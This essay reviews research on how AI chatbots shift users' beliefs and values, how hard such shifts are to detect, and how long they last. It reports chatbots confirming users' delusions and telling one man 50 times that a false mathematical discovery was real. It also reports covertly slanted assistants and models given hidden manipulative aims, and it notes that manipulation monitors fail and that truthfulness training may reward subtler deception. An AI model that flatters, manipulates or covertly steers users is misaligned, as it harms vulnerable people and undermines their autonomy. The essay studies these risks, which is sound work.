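The dilemmas that Lyu and colleagues used state the consequences, which leaves less room for a chatbot to sway people with new facts. It could still affect how far people believe the stated consequences, but it would have to do so across many unrelated stories to produce the pattern they found. A more natural explanation is that people adopted the chatbot's principle, or at least gave it more weight. In practice, that is much like changing a value, whichever side is right about the nature of moral judgements. The study is therefore better evidence than Teng's that AI can change people's values, but it tests a part of morality that people rarely use, since few ever have to decide whether to kill one person to save two.

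### A chatbot told not to take sides

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured value priorities with Schwartz's questionnaire and used chatbots that weren't set up to persuade anyone. They gave 200 Americans three real dilemmas from Reddit, each involving a conflict between personal interests and obligations to others. In one, a man could take a better-paid job in another city, but his partner liked the city where they lived. In another, a young man wanted to move out, but his struggling family relied on him to care for a younger sibling.

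After reading each dilemma, participants wrote advice to the person facing it and answered a third of the questionnaire. For the second dilemma only, 150 of them spent up to ten minutes discussing it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. The researchers had told the models to act as a "thinking partner", without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 instead read a fixed text in which an AI system restated the considerations already present in the dilemma.

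The main measure was the average rating of seven portraits with a personal focus minus the average rating of ten with a social focus. Compared with reading the fixed text, talking to ChatGPT raised this score by 0.43 points, Claude by 0.38, and Gemini by 0.31. These effects range from 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. A person could produce the ChatGPT effect by rating three of the seven personal portraits one point higher.

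Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, the group of values containing power and achievement. Each version of the questionnaire measured this group with only three portraits. The adjusted score for self-transcendence also fell, but people's unadjusted ratings of those portraits changed little. People seem to have briefly cared more about success while caring about others about as much as before.

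Facts about a stranger's job offer shouldn't affect how people describe themselves, so new information is a less likely explanation for this shift. But by the next dilemma, the differences between the groups were close to zero. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's lasting hierarchy of values from the priorities that are active during a particular judgement, and think the conversations changed only the active priorities. A shift that doesn't carry over to the next situation is at most a very brief change in values, though it could still matter if it happened while someone was deciding whether to leave home.

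Rahman and colleagues did not score whether people advised the man to take the job or stay with his partner, so we don't know whether the shift affected their advice.

The cause is also uncertain. Earlier tests had found that the output of commercial language models tends to reflect the values of rich Western countries, which give relatively high priority to personal achievement. Rahman and colleagues think this is the most plausible place to look for an explanation. For example, the models' replies might have focused more on the man's career than on his partner. But people who chatted also spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than people who read the text, and had to write messages about it. Thinking harder about someone's career might make ambition more prominent even without an AI system. To separate the effect of the AI from the effect of extra thought, researchers would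 need a group that spent the same time on the dilemma alone or with another person.

### Beliefs and values compared

Comparing effect sizes may not settle how easily AI changes what people value. The immediate effects below are all in standard deviations, and the last row comes from the experiment on basic income.

| Experiment | What changed | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, second study | The leaning each chatbot argued from | No chatbot | 0.67 to 0.77 |
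| Teng and colleagues | Verdicts on minor wrongs | The same people's first ratings | 0.54 to 0.79 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Value priorities | Reading an AI text | 0.37 to 0.51 |
| Velez and colleagues, open conversation | Attitude to basic income | No persuasive conversation | 0.36 |

The numbers in the last column share a name but aren't in the same unit, so they don't establish that values are easier to change than opinions about a policy, as they seem to. The figures for Teng's experiment divide the average change by the spread of people's changes. Dividing by the spread of their first ratings, which is closer to what most studies do, would turn 0.79 into 1.4 for the same change in ratings.

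Lyu's participants also had more exposure to AI. They discussed 20 dilemmas with a chatbot and then gave verdicts on those same dilemmas, while participants in the basic income experiment had one conversation about one policy. People's starting views matter too. Costello and colleagues chose conspiracy theories that people were unsure about, which left room to move either way, whereas most people already have a settled view of how important their family is. The experiments on values were also much smaller, with between 53 and 274 participants compared with nearly 77,000 in the largest one on political attitudes, and small experiments tend to be published when their results happen to be large.

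A fair comparison would test both kinds of influence on the same decision. Researchers could ask people whether they would report the suspicious neighbour, then randomly assign them to one of two equally long conversations with the same model. One would be designed to convince people that he is more likely to be dangerous. The other would be designed to make them less concerned about wronging an innocent man, without changing their beliefs about the facts. The researchers would count how many people in each group changed their decision, then tell everyone the truth about the neighbour to check that the two conversations had worked in different ways.

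Until someone runs such an experiment, the case that beliefs are easier to change than values rests on the stronger evidence for belief change. Large experiments show that a single conversation can move a specific belief in the direction the persuader chose. For values, the clearest effects of deliberate persuasion are on moral judgments, which new information can also change. The only chatbot experiment cited here that measured value priorities found a shift that had disappeared by the next task. A persuader who wants someone to take a particular action within a week would do better to change a belief than a value.

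AI may still be able to change values. The pre-AI experiments were designed to change them and did so in half an hour, with exercises that a chatbot could repeat every day at almost no cost. Rahman's result suggests that small shifts may also happen unintentionally, in the kind of conversation that people start themselves.

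## Which change is harder to detect

Someone who gets a false belief from a chatbot can check it against evidence. If the chatbot told them that their neighbour has two convictions for assault, they can look up the court records. But if months of conversation have made them care less about wronging innocent people, they can't look up how much they ought to care, and can only compare their present values with their past ones.

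Comparing their present values with their past ones helps people less than it might seem. Even if they remember caring more about something, they will judge the change by the values they have now, and they may find their old scruples naive. People also approve of changes for the better, so their approval doesn't show whether a change was good. A man who no longer pities beggars may be as content with the change as one who no longer wants revenge on his brother.

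Changed values are harder to detect than changed beliefs, especially for outsiders. A researcher can catch a false claim by reading the chatbot's output, without knowing anything about the user. To catch a change in values, the researcher has to know what the user cared about before and after, and decide whether the change was bad.

In one way, changed values are easier to notice, because they affect so many situations. An old friend may see that the user has become more callous. But the friend hasn't read the user's conversations with the AI, and the company that stores them doesn't know how the user treats colleagues, so neither can easily connect the change to the AI.

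### Misleading people with true statements

The contrast is less sharp if a chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose it tells someone that their neighbour comes home at four in the morning, buys large amounts of fertiliser and once shouted at a postman. It leaves out that he works nights and grows roses. Every statement would pass a fact-check, but the user may think there is a 20 percent chance that he is dangerous when the true figure is 2 percent. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o still misled people when told to use only accurate arguments.

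So checking a chatbot's statements isn't enough, even for beliefs. A researcher could also ask users how likely they think the danger is and compare their answers with the true figure. Having to study the users as well as the output removes much of the practical advantage of looking for false beliefs, but the researcher still knows the right answer.

Some beliefs are about questions that nobody knows the answer to. A user may ask whether her boyfriend still loves her or whether a new business will succeed. A confident reply could mislead her badly, and no one could show at the time that it was wrong.

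### What 1.5 million conversations revealed

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to find both kinds of change in real use. The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025, without reading the users' messages themselves. They looked for three kinds of distortion. In reality distortion, the user's beliefs become inaccurate. In value judgement distortion, the user's judgements about what is good or right stop reflecting their own values. In action distortion, what the user does no longer fits their values.

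The paper's example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might instead leave their factual beliefs unchanged but pressure them, without their realising it, into ranking economic needs above the environment. Or the person might still know the facts and care about the forest but, being too busy to write to the council, ask the AI to draft a comment that doesn't express their view.

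Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for distortion, because a single transcript rarely shows what a user valued beforehand. A conversation had severe potential for reality distortion if, for instance, the AI confirmed a user's delusions, as it did for some people who thought intelligence agencies were following them. It had severe potential for value judgement distortion if the user systematically left moral questions to the AI. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

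Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had taken hold. What counted as a sign depended on the kind of distortion.

| Kind of distortion | What counted as a sign that it had taken hold | Share of conversations |
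|---|---|---|
| Reality | The user holds a false belief and voices new conviction, acts on it or regrets having believed it | 0.048% |
| Action | The user acts on the AI's guidance and then regrets it or says it wasn't their own judgement | 0.018% |
| Value judgement | The user adopts a value from the AI and then regrets or disowns it because of the AI's influence | None found |

The first two figures amount to about 720 and 270 conversations. Some users ended relationships or filed documents because of false beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Others sent messages it had drafted for them and came back to complain, and the researchers give "it wasn't me" as one typical phrase.

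### Why the researchers found no changed values

The closer analysis covered 7,883 conversations with at least moderate potential for value judgement distortion, slightly more than the 7,200 for reality distortion, so a lack of opportunity doesn't explain the zero.

The different tests explain more of the gap between the two counts. A false belief counted as soon as the user sounded convinced, but a changed value counted only if the user later rejected it. Most users with distorted beliefs showed no regret and went on believing, so Sharma and colleagues would have found far fewer belief cases if they had required regret there too. The test for values finds people whose original values have returned strongly enough for them to object. It misses people whose values have changed completely, because they have no reason to complain.

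Yet the test for actions also required some sign of regret or disowning, and about 270 cases met it. Actions probably lead to regret sooner because other people respond to them. A man who sends his girlfriend a cold message that an AI wrote may get an angry reply within the hour, while his conversation with the AI is still open. If he has come to value her feelings less, he gets no comparable signal and may realise it only years later. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the count of zero as evidence that value changes did not occur, and compare such changes to the way people can "lose themselves" in a relationship.

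Changed values may also be truly rare after one conversation. We can't tell from the study, because it examined each conversation separately, and a slow change would spread over hundreds of them. The study does show that users hardly ever tell Claude, in the same conversation, that it talked them into values they reject. They occasionally do. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, the classifier apparently flagged some for value judgement distortion that had taken hold, since the paper reports that users rated these well below average.

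Even a higher count would not have been a count of changed values, because the category includes cases in which the AI calls a user's partner "toxic" and the user agrees. That moral judgement may rest entirely on what the user now believes the partner has done.

The ratings also suggest that false beliefs are hard to detect. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which a reality distortion had taken hold, so a developer who relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to find problems would count these conversations as successes.

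### Can people tell that they have been influenced?

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, studied a subtler kind of influence than argument. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant, built on the now very old GPT-3, that offered to finish their sentences and secretly favoured one side. Of those who wrote alone, 35 percent later said social media is good for society, compared with 45 percent of those whose assistant favoured social media. Views shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction.

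Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Among people whose view it supported, 10 percent said its suggestions were not reasonable and balanced, compared with 30 percent of those whose view it opposed. Only about 20 percent of the people it opposed thought it had influenced their argument.

Some of the same researchers tested the idea again with 2,582 people and more divisive subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. People's answers moved almost half a point towards the assistant's side on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. About three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards its side. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that warning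 people about the bias before or after they wrote didn't reduce its influence.

Warnings have worked better on tasks with right answers. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified items with help from an AI system that made systematic mistakes. People who were warned were less likely to adopt the AI's bias. In one experiment, though, the warning did not stop people from following the AI's wrong suggestions, and it reduced their errors only when they later worked alone.

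This contrast fits the outside-standard argument. Someone warned about a classification error can look at the item again, but a warning about bias on the death penalty leaves people only their own opinion to re-examine, and that may already have changed. The tasks differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Both writing studies also measured attitudes, which an assistant could have changed by reminding people of facts.

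People can even lose track of their own opinions within minutes. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) had 140 people at a Swedish university mark on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political proposals. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The tablet had secretly moved two of these to the other side of the scale, so someone who had opposed free homework help for all pupils might now appear to support it. Participants read each answer aloud, and half of them also explained their reasons.

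Participants corrected only half of the switched answers, although they could change any answer by pressing a button. Many gave reasons for a view they had not expressed. When participants rated the proposals again, their attitudes had shifted towards the false answers, and some of the shift remained a week later. The shift was considerably larger among those who had explained their reasons. A second experiment with 232 people had the same results. People with better analytical skills corrected more of the switches, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

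Psychologists call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. It suggests that people would have trouble detecting a change in their own values, because they can only check against their memory of what they used to think. But some participants may have noticed the new answer, thought about it and decided it was reasonable. Many may not have cared much about homework help, and people would presumably notice if an answer about valuing their children were reversed. A gradual change in a broad value lies somewhere between these two cases, and the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to it.

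People are also bad at noticing persuasion through beliefs. Participants in the debating experiments could hardly tell when their partner was making false claims, and users of the covertly slanted chatbot barely noticed its bias. Teng and colleagues inferred that their participants were unaware of the moral persuasion because the participants rated the persuasive and small-talk chatbots similarly. Persuasion through beliefs and persuasion through values seem to differ more in what people can find out later than in what they notice at the time.

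Noticing an influence may not lead people to reject it, either. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote political paragraphs with and without AI. Readers saw them as more opinionated, competent and privileged when they used AI. The writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even after learning about them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people selected a book and could keep it or take cash instead. After a debriefing, the share who kept the book fell by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, though many of them may simply have liked the book.

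### Can an observer tell from the transcript?

An observer who isn't the target of the persuasion might do better. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hidden Puppet Master* with PUPPET, a set of 1,035 conversations. British and American adults each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, which was either harmful, such as making a lonely user dependent on it, or meant to benefit the user. Before and after the conversation, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial, even when the risk is high.

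Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o judge every transcript using instructions from four earlier projects on detecting manipulation and unethical persuasion. Most of these judgements had almost no relation to how far people's beliefs had moved. The exception was an overall rating of persuasiveness, whose correlation with the size of the shift was only 0.14, so it accounted for about 2 percent of the variation.

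The detectors may still recognise manipulation, because the researchers compared their results with the size of each belief shift, whichever way it went. People who rate the same statement twice on a 100-point scale will often give two different numbers, and even an honest conversation can change someone's mind. A perfect detector of manipulative tactics might therefore predict the shifts badly. But the result does show that a developer can't infer how far beliefs moved by counting manipulative tactics.

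Language models did better when asked directly to predict the new rating. Four models saw the transcript and the person's first rating, and their predictions correlated with the real change at between 0.38 and 0.46, but their average error was still 14 to 17 points. Part of this success may come from the first rating alone, since someone who starts at 98 has little room to go up.

The judges were AI models, so we don't know how well people would do. The study also measured beliefs, or something close to them, rather than values. Changed values would probably be harder to detect. An observer reading a transcript full of false claims about investments at least has some idea which beliefs to ask about, but if the transcript is full of warm, sensible advice to put yourself first, the observer can't tell from it whether the user needed to hear that.

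Real-time monitoring has a similar problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the second *International AI Safety Report* that a monitor for manipulation needs a definition of manipulation, and people disagree about how to define it. They add that training models to be truthful can backfire by rewarding deception that is harder to spot. Labelling text as AI-generated has not reduced manipulation.

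### What a working test needs

Neither users nor transcripts are reliable evidence of influence, so detecting it requires an experiment. Researchers have to randomly assign people to different versions of a system and measure each person more than once.

Changed beliefs can be fairly simple to test for. Researchers ask questions with known answers before and after people use the system, and check whether one group ends up further from the truth. They can then correct the errors and ask again. Because the questions have right answers, researchers can also identify individuals with false beliefs, whatever caused them.

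A test for values needs more:

- It has to last for months, since the worry is mostly about slow change.
- It should measure value priorities with questions unrelated to what people discussed, or they may just repeat the chatbot's advice.
- It has to include the correction test, in case a false belief is behind the new ratings.
- It needs some way to tell harmful changes from welcome ones. Researchers could ask people at the start which changes they would be glad of, so that people's new values don't get to judge themselves.

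Detecting slow changes also requires many participants. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups at the usual threshold for statistical significance, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² people in each. That is about 120 people per group for an effect of 0.36, like that of the open conversation about basic income, and 6,400 for a shift of 0.05. If researchers also measure people beforehand, and those answers correlate at 0.8 with the later ones, adjusting for the earlier answers cuts the 6,400 by about two-thirds, to 2,300.

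A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily run such a study, but an outside researcher would need its cooperation or a lot of money. The study would detect only differences between groups. If an assistant made some people more selfish and others less so, the average might not change, though researchers could look for a wider spread of answers. If every assistant pushed people the same way, comparing assistants would not reveal the effect, and researchers would need a group willing to go without AI for months.

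Many false beliefs are easy to detect, but one can be hard to detect if it comes from selective truths or concerns something nobody can check. A lasting change in values is hard to detect in nearly every case, and nobody has yet shown a reliable way to do it from ordinary conversations.

### What the rules cover

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. Another clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

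This wording does not exclude influence through values, because the ban concerns behaviour and not the state of mind behind it. In practice, though, the ban fits false beliefs better. Someone who reports a neighbour because of a lie has clearly not made an informed decision, but someone who has gradually lost concern for the innocent may report him with all the facts right. A lawyer could argue that hidden pressure on a person's values also impairs their ability to decide, but would have to identify a manipulative technique and show that the person would otherwise have decided differently. It would be hard to apply the ban to a shift that nobody designed, like the one Rahman and colleagues measured after neutral-sounding conversations.

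AI developers also set their own thresholds for when a model needs extra safeguards. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, resulting in severe harm. It doesn't mention values, so a model that changed what people care about would reach the threshold only through its effect on what they do. OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and left it to its usage policies and its rules for how models behave.

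Extending such rules to values would be difficult. Bengio and colleagues expect measures against manipulation to also restrict useful educational, emotional and commercial applications. This problem is worse for values than for beliefs. A developer can forbid a model to lie without making it a worse tutor, but a rule against changing people's values could interfere with counselling, because people sometimes go to a human or AI counsellor to learn to care less about one thing and more about another.

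## Which change lasts longer

How long a change lasts depends on how fast it fades on its own, whether it survives correction, and whether something keeps renewing it. A man who hears a lie about his neighbour may believe it for years because nobody contradicts it, then give it up as soon as a policeman explains the mistake. Another man might forget the lie within a week if his friend didn't repeat it every evening.

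### Conspiracy beliefs two months later

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) started this line of work. The researchers asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they believed and give their evidence for it. Each person then talked for about eight minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to change their mind. In the first of two experiments, confidence in the theory, measured from 0 to 100, fell 16.8 points more than in a control group that discussed a neutral topic. The researchers asked again after ten days and after two months, and confidence had not detectably recovered. Even if the 14 percent who missed the follow-up had all returned to their original view, the average effect would still have been 12.7 points.

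The journal *Science* later attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the screening rules described in the paper did not match those in the published analysis. The researchers say the findings hold up when they redo the analysis, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. They still report that belief dropped by about 20 percent and that the drop lasted two months. Only the first experiment, with 748 people in the corrected data, followed up with participants.

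Other experiments have since confirmed the immediate drop, though it is often smaller. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points in one experiment and 14.6 in another. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), an independent team tried the method on conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and found a drop of 7.9 points compared with a control group. The drop was 13.8 points when people thought they were talking to a human. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) had found that the method worked about equally well whether people were told they were talking to an AI or a human. A review of nine trials, cited by Velez and colleagues, puts the average reduction at 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 1.15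 and 0.79 in the two original experiments.

*Just the Facts* and Ballot's experiment measured the drops in belief minutes after the conversation, so they don't test the two-month result. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* does report a lasting reduction. The ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, supported that study.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who had heard an AI argue against conspiracy theories about one event were later more sceptical about a new one. The AI conversations were about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Two months after the Trump conversations, people who had heard the AI's arguments had about half the odds of other participants of believing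 that the truth about a second attempt on Trump would stay hidden from most people. A month after the Kirk conversations, the AI's arguments had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a shooting at a church in Michigan, though belief in conspiracies in general was 3.3 points lower. The conversations may have made some people a little more sceptical, but the evidence is mixed.

### Why fact-checks fade faster

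Ordinary fact-checks have a much worse record. In *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions in the United States, Great Britain and Canada*, Carey, Guess and colleagues (2022) showed people corrections of false claims about the virus. The corrections worked at first, especially on those most inclined to believe the claims. When the same people were surveyed again later, the improvement had gone, even among those who had seen corrections repeatedly.

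One possible reason for the difference is that a fact-check addresses a claim in general, while the AI addressed each person's own reasons for believing it. Someone who has lost their best evidence for a theory may find it hard to believe it again. Another possible reason is that false claims about COVID-19 were so widespread during the pandemic that people who had read a correction soon met the claim again. By contrast, the most common topic in the 2024 conspiracy experiments, according to Ballot and colleagues, was the assassination of President Kennedy, which few people hear new arguments about every day.

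In all these results, people moved towards the truth, and a false belief planted by AI might not last as long. Someone who has stopped believing a conspiracy theory will find support for their new view whenever they look it up, while someone who has just started believing one will often find evidence against it. We don't know how long planted beliefs last, because the researchers who had AI argue for conspiracy theories had to correct the false claims straight afterwards.

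### Surviving correction

Those immediate corrections do show how well a new false belief withstands a challenge. Using the ordinary version of GPT-4o, Costello and colleagues found that a second, corrective conversation lowered belief by 15.4 points, leaving people about 3 points more sceptical than before they had heard any argument. Their experiment with a version without safeguards showed the same pattern.

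Corrections usually achieve less outside the laboratory. *reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) describes a way to score a correction by comparing how much of a false claim's effect it removed with how much remained. If a lie raised belief by 20 points and a correction removed 10, the score would be about zero, because 10 points would remain. The AI's corrections scored extremely well because none of the effect remained, but the beliefs they corrected were only minutes old. According to Costello and colleagues, earlier reviews found that corrections often do little or nothing for highly committed believers.

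There is no comparable test for values. A second chatbot could argue someone back towards their old priorities, but that would be another act of persuasion, and the person might reasonably ask why they should return to the old priorities. The experiments on moral judgement measured how fast the change faded and didn't try to reverse it.

### The puzzle of stable values

Adults' values are fairly stable. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years. They found high *rank-order stability*, which means that people who valued security more than their neighbours did at the start mostly still did so at the end. (Rank order can't reveal a change that affects everyone equally. If every New Zealander had come to care a little more about achievement, they would all have kept their places, which is why researchers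 also look at averages.)

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tested whether changes in people's answers last, using 183 questions from a survey of the same Americans, interviewed three times over four years. Suppose a woman's answer to one question rises from 3 to 5 between the first two interviews. If she has changed her mind, her third answer should be near 5. If she has a settled view and the 5 came from a passing mood, her first two answers should predict the third equally well. Answers to most questions fitted the settled pattern better. Lasting changes did occur, somewhat more often among younger people and on prominent public issues.

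The 183 questions covered attitudes, behaviour and beliefs about the world, so the result isn't specific to values. Kiley and Vaisey's pattern suggests that, at least for small changes, the effect of a brief push wears off by itself, because people seem to have a usual position that they drift back to. So even if values are hard to move, a small change in them may not be hard to reverse, and AI influence of this kind could be rare without being nearly permanent.

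The two ideas are compatible if a person's usual position can change. The Germans who went to school under the Nazis presumably formed their usual view of Jews as children, which would explain why it lasted. A week of propaganda in middle age might have had no lasting effect. On this account, we should worry about influence that lasts long enough, or comes early enough in life, to change the position a person drifts back to. We can't learn from a short experiment whether AI does this.

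### What the follow-ups found

The table gives the effect at the last follow-up as a share of the immediate effect. Where the researchers did not report this share, it was calculated from the two effects.

| Experiment | Kind of outcome | Interval | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024, first experiment | Belief | 2 months | About 100% |
| Velez and colleagues, guided conversation about social media | Attitude | 3 weeks | 60% |
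| Hackenburg and colleagues, experiment with 19 models | Attitude | 1 month | 36 to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, debating experiments | Attitude | 5 to 10 months | 15% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Act | About 4½ months | None detectable |
| Lyu and colleagues, leaning towards rules | Moral judgement | 2 weeks | 59% |
| Lyu and colleagues, leaning towards outcomes | Moral judgement | 2 weeks | 74% |
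| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgement | 14 to 16 days | 118 to 134% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Value priorities | Next task, the same session | Close to none |

Most of these shares are rough. In the conversation about social media, for example, the effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations, but the margin of error on the second figure includes both almost no effect and no fading. The figures for Lyu's experiment compare the two chatbot groups with each other.

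Teng's result stands out because the effect seems to have grown. Teng and colleagues note that when people change their views to match others', the change usually disappears within about three days, and they suggest that persuasion by AI may last longer. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Teng's participants spent five minutes hearing reasons they could remember later, whereas people who merely copy a group's opinion have been given none. Only 47 of the participants came back, and some of the drift towards leniency would probably have happened without the chatbot.

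The studies in the table also differ in what participants judged. Lyu's and Teng's participants judged cases they had already discussed with the chatbot, while Rahman's judged a new dilemma each time. The effect vanished soonest with new dilemmas, which matters because a persuader who wants to change someone's values needs the change to carry over to new situations. The half-hour exercise in benevolence, which used no AI, did better, and its effect was still detectable after four weeks.

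The longest of these intervals is ten months, and the longest for morals or values is about two weeks. None is long enough to compare with schooling, whose effects the German surveys detected decades later.

### What makes a false belief hard to remove

Some false beliefs last because no evidence can count against them. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to argue against conspiracy theories without using facts or reasoning, it lowered belief by only 3.8 points, about a third of the usual drop. An AI with no relevant evidence might do little better. The conversations about Trump come close to testing this, since almost nothing was known about the gunman. The AI spent more time urging caution and asking questions, and still lowered belief by about 7 points compared with the control group. The drop was almost the same for the Kirk killing, even though more was known about it, so a shortage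 of facts may matter less than expected.

A conspiracy theory can also give its believers a reason to distrust anyone who argues against it. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) report from their reading of the transcripts of the 2024 experiments that the people most invested in a theory often resisted, and some dismissed the chatbot as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." To someone who thinks the official sources are part of the plot, a chatbot that quotes them has only shown that it was deceived too. Wardle and colleagues complain that research on AI persuasion mostly measures short-term change. Such replies suggest why this matters, since a person whose belief weakens by a few points during a conversation may later decide that the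 chatbot was just repeating what it had been told.

Having friends who share the belief should also make it more durable, but the evidence is unclear. Costello and colleagues asked people how many of those close to them agreed with their theory. Among the quarter reporting the most agreement, the AI still lowered belief by 7.3 points relative to the control group, compared with about 13 points across all participants. The link between agreement and a weaker effect could easily be due to chance, though the data can't rule out a strong link. These figures also measure belief right after the conversation, before friends had a chance to respond. Only a later survey could show whether friends persuaded the person to believe the theory again.

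### Small pushes, repeated

Renewal can turn a weak influence into a strong one. Suppose each conversation moves a person by *e* points, and a share *r* of the total effect is left by the time of the next conversation. After *n* conversations the effect is

*e* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*<sup>*n*−1</sup>),

which approaches *e* / (1 − *r*) as the conversations continue. If each one is worth 2 points and half the effect is gone by the next, the total never gets above 4. If only a tenth is gone, it climbs towards 20. People who talk to a chatbot every day leave less time for forgetting than people who talk to it once a month, so *r* is higher for them.

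The formula assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which may be wrong. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, Velez and colleagues surveyed users every week and never found a detectable effect of the covert arguments or a clear upward trend. One reason may be that a passing remark has only a brief effect. The estimated effect was 0.099 standard deviations among users whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening in the day before the final survey, 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week, and 0.034 among all users. People who had recently talked about money may have differed from the rest in other ways, so this is only weak evidence. The chatbot also had few chances to renew any effect, because the subject rarely came up.

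### Chatbots that sustained delusions

Renewal is much stronger when the user keeps bringing up the subject and the chatbot keeps agreeing. In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard guessed that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. In 2025, he wrote about accounts from users and worried relatives in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions*. In many of these accounts, the user proposed an unusual idea, the chatbot endorsed it, and the user came back with a bolder version.

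*"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who became convinced that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs show that the chatbot encouraged the idea and reassured her about her sanity. The delusion went away after treatment in hospital but returned three months later. By then she had stopped her antipsychotic medication, gone back to taking prescribed stimulants and continued using chatbots heavily. The case shows a belief coming back while its source was still available, but any of these factors could have caused the relapse, so it doesn't prove that the chatbot was responsible.

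Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, believed for about three weeks in 2025 that he had made a revolutionary discovery in mathematics. *The New York Times* reported that he spent some 300 hours discussing it with ChatGPT and asked more than 50 times whether it was real. The answer was yes each time. It was sensible to check such a surprising belief, but he was checking it with the source that had produced it. The belief collapsed after he described the discovery to Google's Gemini and got the reply that it was very unlikely to be true.

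Østergaard and his colleagues later searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, most often by making delusions worse. That is a small number, but staff would have recorded a patient's chatbot use only if they happened to hear about it. The records also can't show whether the illness or the chatbot use came first, because people who are becoming ill may turn to a chatbot for company. Clinical delusions are also an extreme case, since most people with a false belief have never been psychotic and may be quicker to notice when a chatbot agrees with everything.

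### One conversation and years of use

After one conversation, a changed belief is more likely to last than a changed value. The reduction in conspiracy belief had not faded after two months, while the only shift in value priorities had disappeared by the next task. The difference is smaller than these results suggest, because the belief result comes from one experiment in which people moved towards the truth, and more than half of the change in moral leanings remained after two weeks. A false belief planted in one conversation is also easy to correct if someone tries to correct it.

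Over years of use, the reverse is probably true and changed values last longer, but we have to rely on history and reasoning for this, since no experiment has run nearly that long. A person with a false belief has many chances to come across the facts or, like Brooks, to ask somebody else. A person whose priorities have slowly changed has no such moment of discovery, and will have made choices that keep the new priorities in place. A woman who has come to care more about her career than her friends will have taken the demanding job and let the friendships lapse, and her new colleagues will think her priorities normal.

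False beliefs can last as long if the chatbot keeps confirming them and the user asks nobody else. But if the developer retrained the chatbot to disagree, the user would lose that support at once, whereas the woman's job and colleagues would still be there.

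## How much harm each kind of change does

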